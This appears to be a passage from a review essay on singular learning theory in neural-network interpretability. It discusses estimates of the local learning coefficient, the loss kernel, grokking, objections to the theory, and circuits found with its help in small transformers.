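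Larger networks rarely allow such checks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) notes that the exact λ is known only for special models. It derives upper bounds for a wider class of networks with one hidden layer. The bound matches the known exact value for networks with a single input, but can be higher than the true value for networks with more inputs. Any estimate above the bound is therefore wrong, but an estimate below it could be wrong too.

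Testing only against what people already understand is also risky. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) measured whether two inputs depend on the same weights by checking whether their losses rise and fall together as the weights vary. They began with a transformer trained on two tasks, addition and division modulo 97. The method separated the inputs by task, as expected if the network uses a separate mechanism for each, but they acknowledged that they did not know whether it does.

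They then applied the method to 10,000 photographs and an image classifier. The resulting groups resembled WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories such as animals and vehicles. Comparing the groups with WordNet is a reasonable check on a new method, but a network may group images in some real way that WordNet lacks, which would then look like an error. Researchers could make this problem worse by adjusting a sampler until it reproduces familiar categories.

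### Objections

The most common objection is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. It follows one path through the weights and can get stuck in a solution that no longer has much posterior probability, as happened in the runs that never reached the hexagon. The theory also describes transitions that happen as the amount of data grows, whereas a network usually trains for many steps on a fixed dataset.

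Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* with a study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In their account, λ determines which of the two solutions is preferable, and the details of gradient descent determine when the network switches from one to the other. They add that noisy gradient descent often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior.

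This division is sensible, but it means no longer expecting the theory alone to predict when a circuit forms. Wang and Murfet reply more directly with experiments in which they used posterior calculations to choose training data and then trained with gradient descent. They still describe the link between the posterior and gradient descent as a hypothesis.

Another objection is that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings, including β, the step size and the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some solutions, although λ is always positive. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate for transformers, but have reason to trust how they rank. The ranking is enough to compare two heads if the sampler stays near the trained weights, but Ji and colleagues' results suggest that it may not do so in larger models.

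Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 forum post that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well. It shows that Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low λ, but not why the functions people want a network to learn should have a low λ.

Cullen and colleagues offer part of an answer for small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. They derived formulas for λ in these networks and found that the solution that implements the rule has a lower λ than the one that memorises. A general answer would require the same comparison for language, where nobody can write down the competing solutions. The objection matters less for interpretability, because λ could be a useful measure even if it does not explain generalisation.

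### Whether the theory has found anything new

Induction heads and polygons were known before anyone measured their λ, so finding them again is weak evidence that the theory can discover anything new. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Andrew Gordon and colleagues ran a more open-ended search. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, and grouped the tokens that affected its components in similar ways. The groups covered hundreds of patterns in ordinary prose, mathematics and code, such as words that start a sentence, but people could already name these patterns. The groups also show only that the model treats certain tokens alike, without revealing the mechanism.

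A better candidate comes from Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, in which some first-layer heads of a small transformer seemed to memorise phrases throughout training. To estimate how much information about simple phrases these heads held, the researchers measured λ on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only such phrases. λ fell later in training, which was unexpected because the heads' function had apparently not changed. The researchers suspected that the heads had begun to pass information to the second layer instead.

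They tested this by blocking the connection from these heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. The two layers had formed a joint circuit, which Wang and colleagues describe as previously unidentified. They looked for it because of λ and confirmed it with standard interpretability methods. The model is very small, though, and Ji and colleagues found their circuit in Pythia-1B without the geometry.
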